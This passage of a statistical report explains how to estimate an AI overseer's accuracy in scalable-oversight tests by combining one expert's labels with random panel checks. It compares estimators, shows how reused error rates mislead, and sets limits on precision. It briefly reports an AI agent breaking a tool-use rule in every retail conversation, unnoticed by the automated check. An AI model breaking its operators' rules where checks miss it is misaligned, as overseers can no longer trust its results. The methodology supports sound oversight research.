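The estimated flaw rate is 0.321. The overseer flagged 169.7 + 51.4 = 221.1 of the 321.3 flawed items, a sensitivity of 0.688, and passed 36.4 + 563.5 = 599.8 of the 678.7 sound ones (the unrounded figures), a specificity of 0.884. The table also gives the expert's own score. The expert has a sensitivity of 233.4/321.3 = 0.726, a specificity of 632.0/678.7 = 0.931 and an accuracy of 0.865. Here are the three ways of scoring the overseer side by side:

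| | Expert's labels alone | Checked items alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw rate | 0.280 | 0.330 | 0.321 |
| Overseer's accuracy | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.821 |
| Overseer's sensitivity | 0.643 | 0.682 | 0.688 |
| Overseer's specificity | 0.833 | 0.866 | 0.884 |

The four-group table also explains why the apparent accuracy was too low. The expert is wrong on an estimated 13.5% of items, and the overseer is wrong along with the expert on 4.7%. The overseer therefore shares about a third of the expert's errors, and the apparent and true accuracy would match only if it shared half. If the two raters' errors were independent given the truth, they would share errors on about 3.3% of items. The 4.7% estimate is higher, but it rests on only nine shared errors among the checked items, compared with the six or seven expected under independence. This difference is much too small to show that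 the errors are dependent.

The items both raters passed, the largest group, strongly influence the sensitivity estimate because each flaw the panel finds among them represents about five items in the full set. If the panel had found ten flaws there instead of seven, the estimated sensitivity would have been 0.656 instead of 0.688, and the accuracy 0.805 instead of 0.821.

Small groups cause a different problem, since the formula needs at least one checked item in each. With only 20 checks, there is about a 12% chance that the panel would see none of the 100 items that the overseer passed and the expert flagged. Erdem sets the rate to zero in a group with no checked items, and his simulations showed that, as he suspected, this makes the estimate too low on average. In an oversight test, it would mean treating all 100 items as sound and the overseer as right about them. It is safer to merge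 the unchecked group with another or, if only accuracy is needed, to use the two groups based on S, since a check of 20 items would miss all 220 disagreements less than 1% of the time.

Medical researchers use the same calculation when only some of the patients who take a new test also get the definitive one. They know it as Begg and Greenes' method. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, work through an example with 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Only 471 of them went on to have an angiogram, an invasive test that settles the diagnosis:

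| Scan result | All patients | Had an angiogram | Disease found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1,423 | 427 | 195 |
| Negative | 1,265 | 44 | 5 |

Among the patients with an angiogram, the scan appears to have a sensitivity of 195/200 = 0.975 and a specificity of 39/271 = 0.144. Both figures are misleading because patients with a positive scan were far more likely to have an angiogram. Weighting the positive-scan and negative-scan groups by their shares of all patients gives a sensitivity of 0.819 and a specificity of 0.592.

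This correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had an angiogram were as likely to have the disease as those who did not. Nobody drew the 471 patients at random, so the assumption could be false. A method that allows the disease to affect who gets an angiogram put the sensitivity at 0.712, compared with 0.819 under this correction. In an oversight test, drawing the panel's cases at random makes the assumption true by design, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose between two such estimates.

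### Labour statistics and auditing

Swensen (1988), in *Estimating Change in a Proportion by Combining Measurements*, describes a similar problem that the Norwegian statistical office faced with employment. Administrative registers, mainly from the social security system, record whether each person belongs to the labour force. They cover everyone but are not accurate enough for official statistics, partly because updates arrive late and partly because their definitions differ from the official ones. A quarterly interview survey gives accurate answers for a sample. Swensen combined the two with Tenenbein's estimator, sorting the people interviewed by their register status and weighting each group by its share of the population.

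Statistics Norway later used register status in this way to deal with survey non-response. Its *Immigrant Labour Market Statistics from the Norwegian Labour Force Survey* (2012) describes post-stratification by age, gender, register-based employment status and country of birth. This produced a lower employment rate for immigrants than the ordinary procedure, and the agency considered the lower figure more realistic. Non-response could also occur in an oversight test if the panel fails to settle some of the items drawn for it. Leaving those items out assumes they resemble the settled items in the same group, which is doubtful if the panel gave up on them because they were hard.

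Auditing is closer still to scoring an overseer, because auditors also check other people's checks. In *A two-phase sampling scheme with applications to auditing* (Barnett, Haworth and Smith, 2001), the UK's National Audit Office receives the results of tests that a client's internal auditors have run on a large random sample of transactions. It then retests some of those transactions. Barnett and his co-authors found that maximum likelihood gives a fairly simple estimate of the share of transactions in error. For the amount of money in error, they found no method that was best in all conditions. An experimenter who weights flaws by their potential harm would probably have the same difficulty.

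A single expert's labels sometimes have only one kind of error. *Double Checking for Two Error Types* extends an earlier model in which the first auditor can miss errors but never raises a false alarm. In that model, a second auditor would learn nothing from rechecking records the first had marked as wrong. The running example needs the extended version, which allows both kinds of error. Of the 57 checked items that the expert called flawed, the panel found 10 to be sound.

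### Scoring several overseers with one panel sample

A panel verdict is about the item, so the experimenter can use the same 200 verdicts to score any overseer that judges all 1,000 items. The only new data needed to compute S and Y are the new overseer's verdicts. Panel samples are expensive, and reusing one spreads its cost over every overseer in the test. But the rates of 94% and 40% apply to the first overseer, so the experimenter has to estimate them again for each new one.

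Suppose a second overseer agrees with the expert on 850 items. The panel has checked 167 of these, and the second overseer is right on 155. It disagrees with the expert on the other 150 items. The panel has checked 33 of these, and the second overseer is right on 17. Its estimated accuracy is 0.85 × 155/167 + 0.15 × 17/33 = 0.866, which is 4.5 percentage points higher than the first overseer's 0.821.

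A paired comparison makes better use of the data. When two overseers give the same verdict on an item, either both are right or both are wrong. The difference between their scores on that item is exactly zero whatever the truth is, so only the items on which they disagree matter. On each of those, exactly one overseer is right, and the expert's label sides with one of them:

| | All items | Items the panel checks | First overseer right | Second overseer right |
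|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers agree | 830 | 163 | 148 | 148 |
| Overseers disagree, expert sides with the first | 50 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Overseers disagree, expert sides with the second | 120 | 27 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 161 | 172 |

Post-stratifying the difference gives 50 × (4 − 6)/10 + 120 × (20 − 7)/27 = −10 + 57.8 = 47.8 items, or a lead of 4.8 points for the second overseer. The expert's labels alone would give it a lead of (120 − 50)/1,000 = 7 points. The expert's errors make both overseers look worse, but they also make the gap between them look larger than it is.

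The paired estimate of 4.8 points is close to the 4.5 from subtracting two separate estimates, but the two methods can differ greatly in precision. Swensen's analysis of how to estimate the change in employment between two surveys shows why. In this analogy, each survey date corresponds to an overseer and each person to an item. He constructed three numerical examples in which few people changed status and the registers were accurate to different degrees.

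Suppose the survey interviews the same people both times and the registers cover a much larger population. For the three examples, Swensen's formulas then give the difference between two separately post-stratified estimates 17% to 26% of the variance that two independent survey samples would give without the registers. Subtracting one survey average from the other gives about 8%, because most of the sampling error cancels when the same people are in both samples. Post-stratifying each survey by that date's register alone adjusts the two averages differently and undoes part of the cancellation. Swensen notes that tracking individuals across both dates would allow more efficient estimators. An oversight test can do this by grouping items by both overseers' verdicts and the expert's label.

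The comparison still depends on only 37 panel verdicts, because the overseers agree on the other 163 checked items. If two overseers seldom disagree, the panel may check almost no items on which they differ, even if its sample is large enough to score each overseer well.

Overseers scored on the same panel sample also share its sampling error. If the sample happens to contain few of the flaws that a certain kind of overseer misses, every overseer of that kind gets too high a score. An experimenter who tries fifty overseers on the same 200 checked items and keeps the best will tend to pick one whose score was raised by chance, so its estimated accuracy will be too high on average. Scoring the chosen overseer on a fresh random panel sample removes this bias. Estimates will also be too high if the panel's verdicts are used to train or tune the overseers. An overseer that has learned the answers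 to the checked items will do better on those than on the rest, and the estimator will extend that advantage to all 1,000.

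## Other ways to combine the labels, and reusing a correction on new overseers

The post-stratified estimator puts the first overseer's accuracy at 0.821. Work on imperfect AI judges also uses the Rogan-Gladen correction and *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), a method for combining many machine predictions with a few true labels. On the running data, Rogan-Gladen gives 0.852 and plain PPI gives 0.835. A tuned version of PPI, known as PPI++, gives 0.821 again. All of these formulas use the share of items on which the overseer and the expert agree (0.780) and the following counts from the 200 checked items:

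| | Agrees with the expert | Disagrees with the expert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer right | 141 | 20 | 161 |
| Overseer wrong | 9 | 30 | 39 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

### Four estimates from the same labels

The Rogan-Gladen correction works backwards from the error rates of the cheap label. Let r be the share of the overseer's correct verdicts that match the expert's label, here 141/161 = 0.876. Let w be the share of its wrong verdicts that differ from the expert's label, here 30/39 = 0.769. An overseer with accuracy A should then agree with the expert on a share Ar + (1 − A)(1 − w) of all items. The observed share is 0.780, and solving for A gives

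A = (0.780 + w − 1)/(r + w − 1) = 0.549/0.645 = 0.852.

The denominator is the J of the three-rater equations, except that it now measures how well S indicates Y.

Plain PPI starts from the same 0.780 and adds the average error that the panel found in S. Among the checked items, the overseer agrees with the expert on 150 but is right on 161, so S is too low by 11/200 = 0.055. The estimate is 0.780 + 0.055 = 0.835.

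PPI++ starts from the panel's own result on the checked items, 0.805, and adjusts it for the make-up of the sample. The overseer agrees with the expert on 78% of all items but only 75% of the checked ones, so the estimate is

0.805 + λ(0.780 − 0.750).

The experimenter chooses the multiplier λ that minimises the variance. For yes-or-no labels, this is the difference between the overseer's accuracy on agreements and on disagreements, 0.94 − 0.40 = 0.54. The estimate is then 0.805 + 0.54 × 0.03 = 0.821. (Some papers average the cheap labels over the unchecked items only. Here that would make the gap 0.0375 and the best λ 0.432, and the product is the same.)

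PPI++ and post-stratification agree because S has only two values, and a straight line can pass through any two points. The overseer's accuracy given S is exactly 0.40 + 0.54S. Averaging this over all items gives the post-stratified estimate, 0.40 + 0.54 × 0.780, while averaging over only the checked items gives the panel's result, 0.40 + 0.54 × 0.750 = 0.805. The two averages differ by 0.54 × 0.03, which is the PPI++ adjustment.

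If the expert gave each answer a rating instead, the accuracies at the different ratings might not lie on a straight line. Chen and colleagues simulated three ratings and a continuous measure of true quality. As they made the relationship less linear, the PPI++ intervals stayed valid but were wider than those from a separate average for each rating.

Plain PPI is the special case λ = 1. Rogan-Gladen fits the same form with λ = 1/J, as Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows algebraically. So the estimates differ only in how strongly they respond to the three-point gap between the checked items and the full set:

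| Method | λ | Estimate | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked items alone | 0 | 0.805 | 2.7 |
| PPI++ and post-stratification | 0.54 | 0.821 | 2.3 |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 0.835 | 2.6 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.55 | 0.852 | 3.5 |

The standard error is the typical size of an estimate's chance error. These figures assume that the 1,000 items are a random sample from a larger population and that the 94% and 40% are the true rates.

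In this example, Rogan-Gladen does worse than ignoring the expert's labels and using the checked items alone. It does better only if the squared correlation between S and Y exceeds one half, and here that squared correlation is about 0.35. Plain PPI beats the checked items alone only if the best λ exceeds one half, and here the best λ is 0.54, just above that threshold.

Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples plain PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the cheap labels are perfect, in which case the variances are equal. The table suggests why. The variance grows with the square of the distance between λ and its best value. That best value is a difference between two rates, so it can't be more than 1, while 1/J can't be less than 1 if S is any better than guessing. Plain PPI, with λ = 1, is therefore closer to the best value than Rogan-Gladen, with λ = 1/J.

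In their simulations, with 2,000 items and judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time, PPI++ typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI. With the 60% judges, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. On the chatbot comparisons described earlier, where each estimate used only 41 to 49 human labels, the average width of a 90% interval was 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for plain PPI, and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen, which at the upper end rules out almost no possible values.

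Tuning also matters with real AI judges. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared successive versions of AI coding agents, using software tests as the reference. With 80 randomly chosen tasks labelled for both versions, the 95% interval for the difference in success rates was 14.9 percentage points wide without the AI judge's verdicts, 19.8 with plain PPI, and 14.2 with PPI++. Plain PPI widened the interval because it gave far too much weight to verdicts that added little information in this comparison.

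### A more general formula, and estimators that accept some bias

*Augmented inverse-probability weighting* (AIPW) includes plain PPI and post-stratification as special cases. For each item i, let mᵢ be a prediction of Yᵢ from cheap information, φᵢ the probability that the panel checks the item, and Cᵢ either 1 if the panel checks it or 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is

(1/N) Σ [mᵢ + (Cᵢ/φᵢ)(Yᵢ − mᵢ)].

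In the running example every φ is 0.2, so each prediction error the panel finds counts five times. If the prediction is S, the predictions average 0.780 and the errors on the checked items add up to 11. The correction is 5 × 11/1,000 = 0.055, which gives the plain PPI estimate of 0.835. If the prediction is 0.94 for agreements and 0.40 for disagreements, the result is the post-stratified estimate of 0.821.

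Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. Ameur and colleagues prove this for independent random checks with known probabilities, provided no item's panel verdict goes into its own prediction. They meet that condition by dividing the items into batches and predicting each batch's verdicts from the other batches. The predictions can use information besides the expert's label, such as the length of the answer or the expert's stated confidence. Dividing by φᵢ also corrects for unequal checking rates.

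The efficiency results for PPI++ and post-stratification assume large samples. With a small panel sample, a slightly biased estimator can have a smaller total error. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) fit the same likelihood as Chen and colleagues but keep each of the judge's error rates within a 75% credible interval calculated from the human labels. Given those labels and no prior preference for any value, each error rate has a 75% chance of being inside its interval.

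On the running data, the limits would be about 0.84 to 0.90 for r and 0.17 to 0.32 for 1 − w. The unrestricted fit, at 0.893 and 0.262, lies inside them, so the answer would still be 0.821. The limits change the answer only when the fit falls outside them, as can happen when the checked sample is small and unbalanced.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and on unsafe chatbot answers. It reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, by up to about 9%, and a version that grouped items by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. Their mathematical analysis covers only error rates fixed at a single value, not those restricted to a range. If the fixed values are wrong, the bias remains however much data the experimenter collects, so the unrestricted estimate eventually becomes more accurate.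 When failures are rare, most of the bias comes from a wrong false-alarm rate, so an experimenter who expects few failures should be especially wary of guessing that rate for the cheap rater.

*Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels* (Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg, 2026) describes Maven, a Bayesian model with a similar trade-off. Maven combines a few expert labels with many labels from less skilled people. Its estimates are less biased than those from the crowd alone and less variable than those from the experts alone, and Meta has used it to measure models in production. A random panel draw can offer a stronger guarantee against bias, but Maven may be a good choice if expert labels are very scarce.

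### The argument for Rogan-Gladen

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen despite its large variance because it remains unbiased when the share of correct answers differs between the human-checked data and the test. They assume only that the judge accepts right answers at the same rate in both sets, and that the same is true for wrong answers.

The judge in their example accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Suppose that 75% of the answers in the human-checked set are right, but 50% of those in the test set are. The judge then accepts 60% of the test answers. Rogan-Gladen gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50, which is correct. In the checked set, 90% of the accepted answers and 30% of the rejected ones are right, so post-stratification gives 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.66. Plain PPI gives 0.60, because the judge's two kinds of error happen to cancel in the checked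 set, so PPI makes no correction.

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations that held the share of right answers at 50% in the test and varied it from 25% to 75% in the checked set. They argue that such shifts are common because teams often collect human labels once, in advance, while test data keep arriving in new batches. Their method for choosing how many right and wrong answers to put in the checked set also creates a shift on purpose. An experimenter with a panel can't copy that step directly, because nobody knows which items are flawed until the panel has judged them.

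Drawing a new random sample from the test's own items removes the shift, because the selection doesn't depend on whether the overseer is right. Any difference that remains in a particular sample is due to chance.

In the running example, the three-point gap in agreement between the checked items and the full set is due to this kind of luck. If r and w were unchanged, a real shift in accuracy would have to be 3/0.645 = 4.7 points to produce that gap, and Rogan-Gladen adds this amount to the panel's 0.805. But a random draw with three points too few agreements should understate accuracy by only 3 × 0.54 = 1.6 points on average, so Rogan-Gladen overcorrects. It allows for a shift that the random draw has already ruled out, which raises the standard error from 2.3 points to 3.5.

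The two papers disagree less than their recommendations suggest. Chen and colleagues assume a random split between labelled and unlabelled items and leave shifts between the two to future work. Lee and colleagues also assume no shift in their main analysis, and they acknowledge that Rogan-Gladen can have a higher variance than the alternatives. They tested seven AI judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, and none was accurate enough for Rogan-Gladen to beat the human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. An experimenter who can draw the panel's items from the test itself has no good reason to choose Rogan-Gladen.

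### Reusing old error rates on a new overseer

Because the Rogan-Gladen correction tolerates shifts, an experimenter could try to save money by paying for one panel sample, estimating r and w from it, and using those estimates to correct the scores of all later overseers. This works only if r and w are the same for every overseer, which is unlikely because both depend on the overseer as well as on the expert. 1 − w is the share of the overseer's mistakes that the expert also makes, so an overseer that tends to make different mistakes has a different w even if the expert's labels haven't changed.

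The second overseer in the running example agrees with the expert on 850 items. Among the checked items it is wrong on 28, and the expert makes the same mistake on 12 of those (43%), compared with 9 of 39 (23%) for the first overseer. With counts this small, the difference could be due to chance, but they are enough to show the arithmetic. The second overseer's own rates are r = 155/172 = 0.901 and w = 16/28 = 0.571, and with these the Rogan-Gladen estimate of its accuracy is 0.892. With the first overseer's rates, the estimate is (0.850 + 0.769 − 1)/0.645 = 0.960, which is higher because the reused correction counts some of the mistakes the second overseer shares with the expert as correct answers.

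If an overseer copied the expert's label on every item, the reused correction would give it an accuracy of 0.769/0.645 = 1.19, which the experimenter would have to cap at 1. Its true accuracy would be the same as the expert's, which is estimated at 0.865.

Ameur and colleagues give the general formula for the error in large samples, and Fiedler derives an equivalent one. Let r₀, w₀ and J₀ be the old values, and let A, r and w belong to the new overseer. The new overseer agrees with the expert on a share Ar + (1 − A)(1 − w) of the items. Putting that share into the Rogan-Gladen formula with the old rates, and subtracting A, leaves

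bias = [A(r − r₀) + (1 − A)(w₀ − w)]/J₀.

For the second overseer this is (0.892 × 0.025 + 0.108 × 0.198)/0.645 = 0.068, which is the difference between 0.892 and 0.960. The two terms can cancel, but they don't have to. Dividing by J₀ magnifies whatever remains, so a small change in the rates causes the most error when the cheap labels are poor.

Reusing a correction is even less suitable for comparing overseers. Applying the same correction to every overseer widens the gaps between their scores but keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't fix a wrong ranking. The second overseer's uncorrected lead of 7 points becomes 7/0.645 = 10.9 points, whereas the paired estimate from the panel's verdicts was 4.8. Switching to PPI++ doesn't help, because Fiedler shows that its multiplier has to be 1/J if the labels come from a different system, which makes it the same as Rogan-Gladen.

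Ameur and colleagues measured the damage in a partly simulated benchmark with four AI agents whose success rates an AI judge had to score. The judge's accuracy depended on the agent's record of actions, and the agents produced different kinds of record. The reused correction had an advantage that no real experimenter has, since it used the exact average error rates instead of estimates. It did badly all the same:

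| Over 250 runs | Reused correction | Random audit with AIPW |
|---|---|---|
| Largest bias for any agent | 0.245 | below 0.003 |
| Average absolute error | 0.168 | 0.023 |
| How often 95% intervals contained the truth | 1.6% | 93.9% |

The reused correction never put the four agents in the right order. The audit in the table checked every item with equal probability. A version that checked uncertain items more often did slightly better, with an average error of 0.021. The benchmark has varying error rates by design, so it shows how badly reuse can fail but not how often.

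Reusing a correction also worked poorly on real systems. Li studied 20 upgrades of AI coding agents on 250 software issues, using three AI judges, which gave 60 comparisons. Without any correction, the judges' estimate of the change in success rate was off by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Correcting it with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points and made the estimate worse in 59 of the 60 comparisons.

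Some of this is noise, because the judges were poor (median J between 0.19 and 0.38) and dividing by a small J magnifies chance errors. But when Li simulated judges whose error rates did not depend on the agent, the correction multiplied the average error by only 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data. The real judges' error rates changed between versions. They accepted a larger share of the faulty code from more capable agents than from weaker ones on the same tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.82 between capability and false acceptance.

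Software tests are an imperfect reference, and a separate AI model disputed 23% of the test failures that most judges had accepted. But these disputes were no more frequent for capable agents, so errors in the tests probably don't explain the pattern. If expert humans respond the same way, error rates measured on an older AI system's answers will make an overseer of a newer system look better or worse than it is.

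A judge's error rates can also change because of a habit of the model being judged that has little to do with its ability. In customer-service conversations about retail orders, GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, according to the final state of the database. GPT-6 Sol, as the judge, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead. Li traced much of this to a rule against using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke the rule in every conversation, and the database check did not test for that. Error rates measured on GPT-4o's conversations could not have corrected for this.

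Fiedler found a similar reversal on multiple-choice biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but an AI judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting with the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. PPI++ with labels for both models correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval that just excluded the true figure.

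Reusing error rates can give a wrong result even after a test finds no clear sign that they differ between models. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in J between the two models. Their true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart, but the reused correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The test also needs true labels for both models, which reuse was supposed to make unnecessary.

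A more careful experimenter could let the error rates vary with each item's features and reuse them only for similar items. Ameur and colleagues tried this with 48 combinations of length, type of task and amount of tool use. With 600 old labels, the combinations with enough labels to use covered only 21% of the new items, and the average error was 0.188. With 4,800 old labels, coverage rose to 80%, but the average error was still 0.077. A random check of 12% of the new items kept the average error between 0.018 and 0.020.

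None of this is necessary if the new overseer judges the same items as the old one, because the existing panel verdicts can be used to score it too. New items, especially from a new AI system, require a fresh panel sample.

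## How much precision the cheap labels add

The post-stratified estimate of 0.821 has two sources of chance error. The share of agreements with the expert may be higher or lower in the 1,000 items than in the population they come from, and the 200 checked items may give the wrong accuracy for the agreements or the disagreements. A larger test reduces the error in the shares, but only more panel verdicts reduce the error in the accuracies.

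The variance of a single item's true score Y divides in the same way. Write p for the overseer's accuracy. Because Y is either 0 or 1, its variance is p(1 − p), and this is the sum of a part between the two groups and a part within them:

between = π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

within = πμ₁(1 − μ₁) + (1 − π)μ₀(1 − μ₀).

Let K be the between-group part as a share of the total. The group shares come from all N items, so averaging divides the between-group part by N. The accuracies within the groups come from the n checked items, so the within-group part is divided by n. In large samples, therefore,

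variance of the estimate = p(1 − p)[K/N + (1 − K)/n].

Swensen credits Tenenbein with reading the formula as a weighted average of the variance that N panel verdicts would give and the variance that n would give. K, the reliability coefficient, equals the squared correlation between S and Y. The expert's labels are as good as panel verdicts on every item if K is 1 and add nothing if K is 0.

In the running example,

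K = 0.78 × 0.22 × (0.94 − 0.40)²/(0.821 × 0.179) = 0.34.

(The checked items alone gave about 0.35, because they contain slightly too many disagreements.) The standard error is the square root of 0.147 × (0.34/1,000 + 0.66/200), which is 0.0231.

A more intuitive measure is the number of panel verdicts that would give the same precision on their own. This effective number is n/[1 − K(1 − f)], where f = n/N. For the 200 checked items it is about 275, so the other 800 expert labels add as much precision as 75 more panel verdicts would. Doubling the test to 2,000 items would raise the effective number only to 288, and no number of expert labels could raise it above n/(1 − K), or 303.

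### Why an accurate expert can have a low K

When every verdict is either "flawed" or "sound", S equals Y exactly when the expert is right. The apparent score is therefore correct on an estimated 86.5% of items, but K is only 0.34. K depends on how well the expert's label separates the items the overseer gets right from those it gets wrong. If the overseer seldom errs, most of its disagreements with the expert are the expert's mistakes, so the label separates them poorly.

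Suppose the expert is right on 85% of items, regardless of whether the overseer is right, and the overseer is 98% accurate. Out of 1,000 items the overseer makes 20 mistakes, and the expert disagrees with 17 of them. But the expert also disagrees with 147 of the overseer's 980 correct verdicts. The overseer is right on 99.6% of the agreements and still on 90% of the disagreements, which gives a K of 0.07. The same expert is much more useful for scoring a weaker overseer:

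| Overseer's accuracy | K | Worth of 200 panel verdicts in a test of 1,000 items | Worth with unlimited expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.49 | 329 | 392 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 288 | 323 |
| 90% | 0.26 | 252 | 269 |
| 95% | 0.15 | 228 | 237 |
| 98% | 0.07 | 212 | 215 |

The bottom row is less discouraging than it looks, because a very accurate overseer's score varies little from sample to sample. With 200 panel verdicts and no expert labels, the standard error at 98% accuracy is only one percentage point. That is still large compared with the 2% error rate, though, if the experimenter cares about the error rate.

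Chen, Guo and Li (2026) give a real example of the same problem in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. They used an image classifier to help estimate the share of skin images that showed melanoma, which was 1.8%. The classifier's AUROC was 0.83, meaning that it scored a random melanoma image higher than a random benign one 83% of the time, but K was still below 0.05. Detecting a change of one percentage point would require 1,296 laboratory-confirmed diagnoses with the classifier and 1,334 without it.

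K can even be zero. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this can happen at any rate of agreement between the cheap and true scores from 50% to just under 100%, even if the cheap score is right on average. For example, if an overseer agrees with the expert on 900 of 1,000 items, and is right on 810 of those and on 90 of the other 100, its apparent and true accuracy are both 90%, and the expert is right on 82% of items. The overseer is right 90% of the time whether or not the expert agrees, so the expert's label carries no information about Y. The experimenter can't simply rely on the apparent score either, because showing that it is unbiased takes as many panel verdicts here as estimating the accuracy directly.

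K also depends on the quantity being estimated. For the overseer's sensitivity, dividing the variance the same way, with the four combinations of O and E as groups, gives a K of about 0.55. The standard error is 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the checked items alone, so the 200 panel verdicts give as much precision as about 357 would without the expert's labels. The gain is larger than for accuracy because sensitivity concerns only flawed items, and the expert's labels indicate fairly well which items those are.

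For the difference between the two overseers, K is only about 0.16. The second overseer's lead of 4.8 points has a standard error of 2.7, so the data don't clearly show that the second overseer is better. Chen, Guo and Li warn that the correlation for a paired difference can be much higher or lower than the correlations for the separate scores, so an experimenter who plans to compare overseers needs a value of K for the difference between them.

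### When expert labels can at most halve the panel's work

Dorner and colleagues studied AI judges that score other AI systems. Their main theorem is that K is at most one half if the judge's scores are right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated system is. Since the effective number of true labels is at most n/(1 − K), the cheap labels can then at most double it from n to 2n. They also prove that no unbiased estimator can exceed this limit when the scores are yes-or-no and the true labels come from a simple random sample.

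In the most favourable case, the overseer and the expert are each wrong on 50 of 1,000 items, and never on the same one. They then disagree on 100 items, which include all of the overseer's mistakes. K is still limited because the overseer is right on half of those 100 items, and only the panel can tell which half. The within-group variance is 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025, out of a total of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so K is 1 − 0.025/0.0475 = 0.47. If the expert instead shared 25 of the overseer's 50 mistakes, K would drop to 0.22.

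The theorem also covers human labellers, and it applies directly to an oversight test because the share of items on which S is right is the expert's own accuracy. The bound holds whenever the single expert is no more accurate than the overseer, with both measured against the panel. This is common in scalable oversight, where the aim is often to build an overseer that does better than one unaided expert. As the overseer improves, the experimenter has to rely more on the panel.

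In the running example, the second overseer and the expert both have an accuracy close to 0.865. This overseer's K is 0.19, well inside the bound, and with the expert's labels added, the 200 panel verdicts score it about as precisely as 235 would alone. The first overseer is slightly less accurate than the expert, so the bound of two doesn't apply. Dorner and colleagues give a more general bound for judges that make ε times as many mistakes as the evaluated system, where ε is at most 1. The limit for PPI++ is then 2/ε. The expert makes about three quarters as many mistakes as the first overseer, so the limit is about 2.7, while the actual ceiling is 1.5.

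An expert provides more information by giving a probability instead of a verdict, but Dorner and colleagues prove that the gain from PPI++ with such labels has a similar limit, a factor of two. They also measured the gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge. Using the judge's probabilities always helped, but the gain stayed below two when the judge evaluated the stronger Claude 3.5 or the slightly weaker GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. With yes-or-no scores, gains on MMLU exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for experts comparing chatbot answers, some gains came close to two but none reached it. These models are old, but the theorem depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the evaluated system's, not on which models are used.

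The limit can be avoided if checking an answer is much easier than producing one, because the expert can then be far more accurate than the system under test. This helps less when the system under test also checks answers, since it then has the same task as the expert. The theorem also assumes that every item has the same chance of a panel check, so varying that chance may be another way around the limit.

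### Gains in practice

The formula predicts real gains well. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) combined human and AI preferences between pairs of language models. For each pair, it repeatedly resampled the data with different numbers of human labels and compared the error with and without the AI preferences. The AI preferences reduced the number of human labels needed by almost exactly the amount the formula predicts from the correlation.

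Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, measured the gain in statistical power in simulations with 1,000 judge-scored items and several kinds of data and hypothesis test. At a K of 0.4, the human labels gave as much power as 1.57 times as many labels would have given without the judge, on average, and 1.36 times as many in the least favourable setting. At 0.6 the multiple was about 2.3, but at 0.2 the gain could be as small as 6%. Arawjo advises aiming for a K of at least 0.4 and against using a judge below 0.2. The running example's K of 0.34 is high enough to be useful but below the recommended level.

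Chen, Guo and Li also applied their formulas to two data sets where the cheap predictions were better than in the melanoma study. For average blood pressure, models based on traits such as age and weight had a K of 0.22 to 0.26 and reduced the measurements needed from 187 to between 142 and 149. For the mix of two types of pancreatic cell, a model that used only the cell's donor had a K of 0.14 and reduced the expert labels needed from 785 to 740. A model using the activity of a single gene had a K of 0.97, but the study would still need 325 expert labels because only 500 further cells had predictions. When cheap labels are nearly perfect, the number of items limits precision. In held-out data, the planned samples achieved at least the intended power in all three applications.

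Adding an AI judge's scores can also reduce precision. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) simulated tests in which humans rated a random 10% of the items and an AI judge scored all of them, with the multiplier λ set on separate labelled data. Adding the judge's raw probabilities raised the effective number of human ratings by 2% on one task and lowered it by 40% on a coding task. The intervals still contained the true value about 95% of the time.

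These cheap labels all came from AI systems or statistical models. A single human expert's K against a panel could be higher or lower, so the experimenter needs a pilot study to estimate it.

### Planning the number of panel verdicts

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the difference Δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Without expert labels, the experimenter would need

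n* = p(1 − p)(2.8/Δ)²

panel verdicts. With expert labels on N items, setting the two variances equal gives

n = (1 − K)/(1/n* − K/N).

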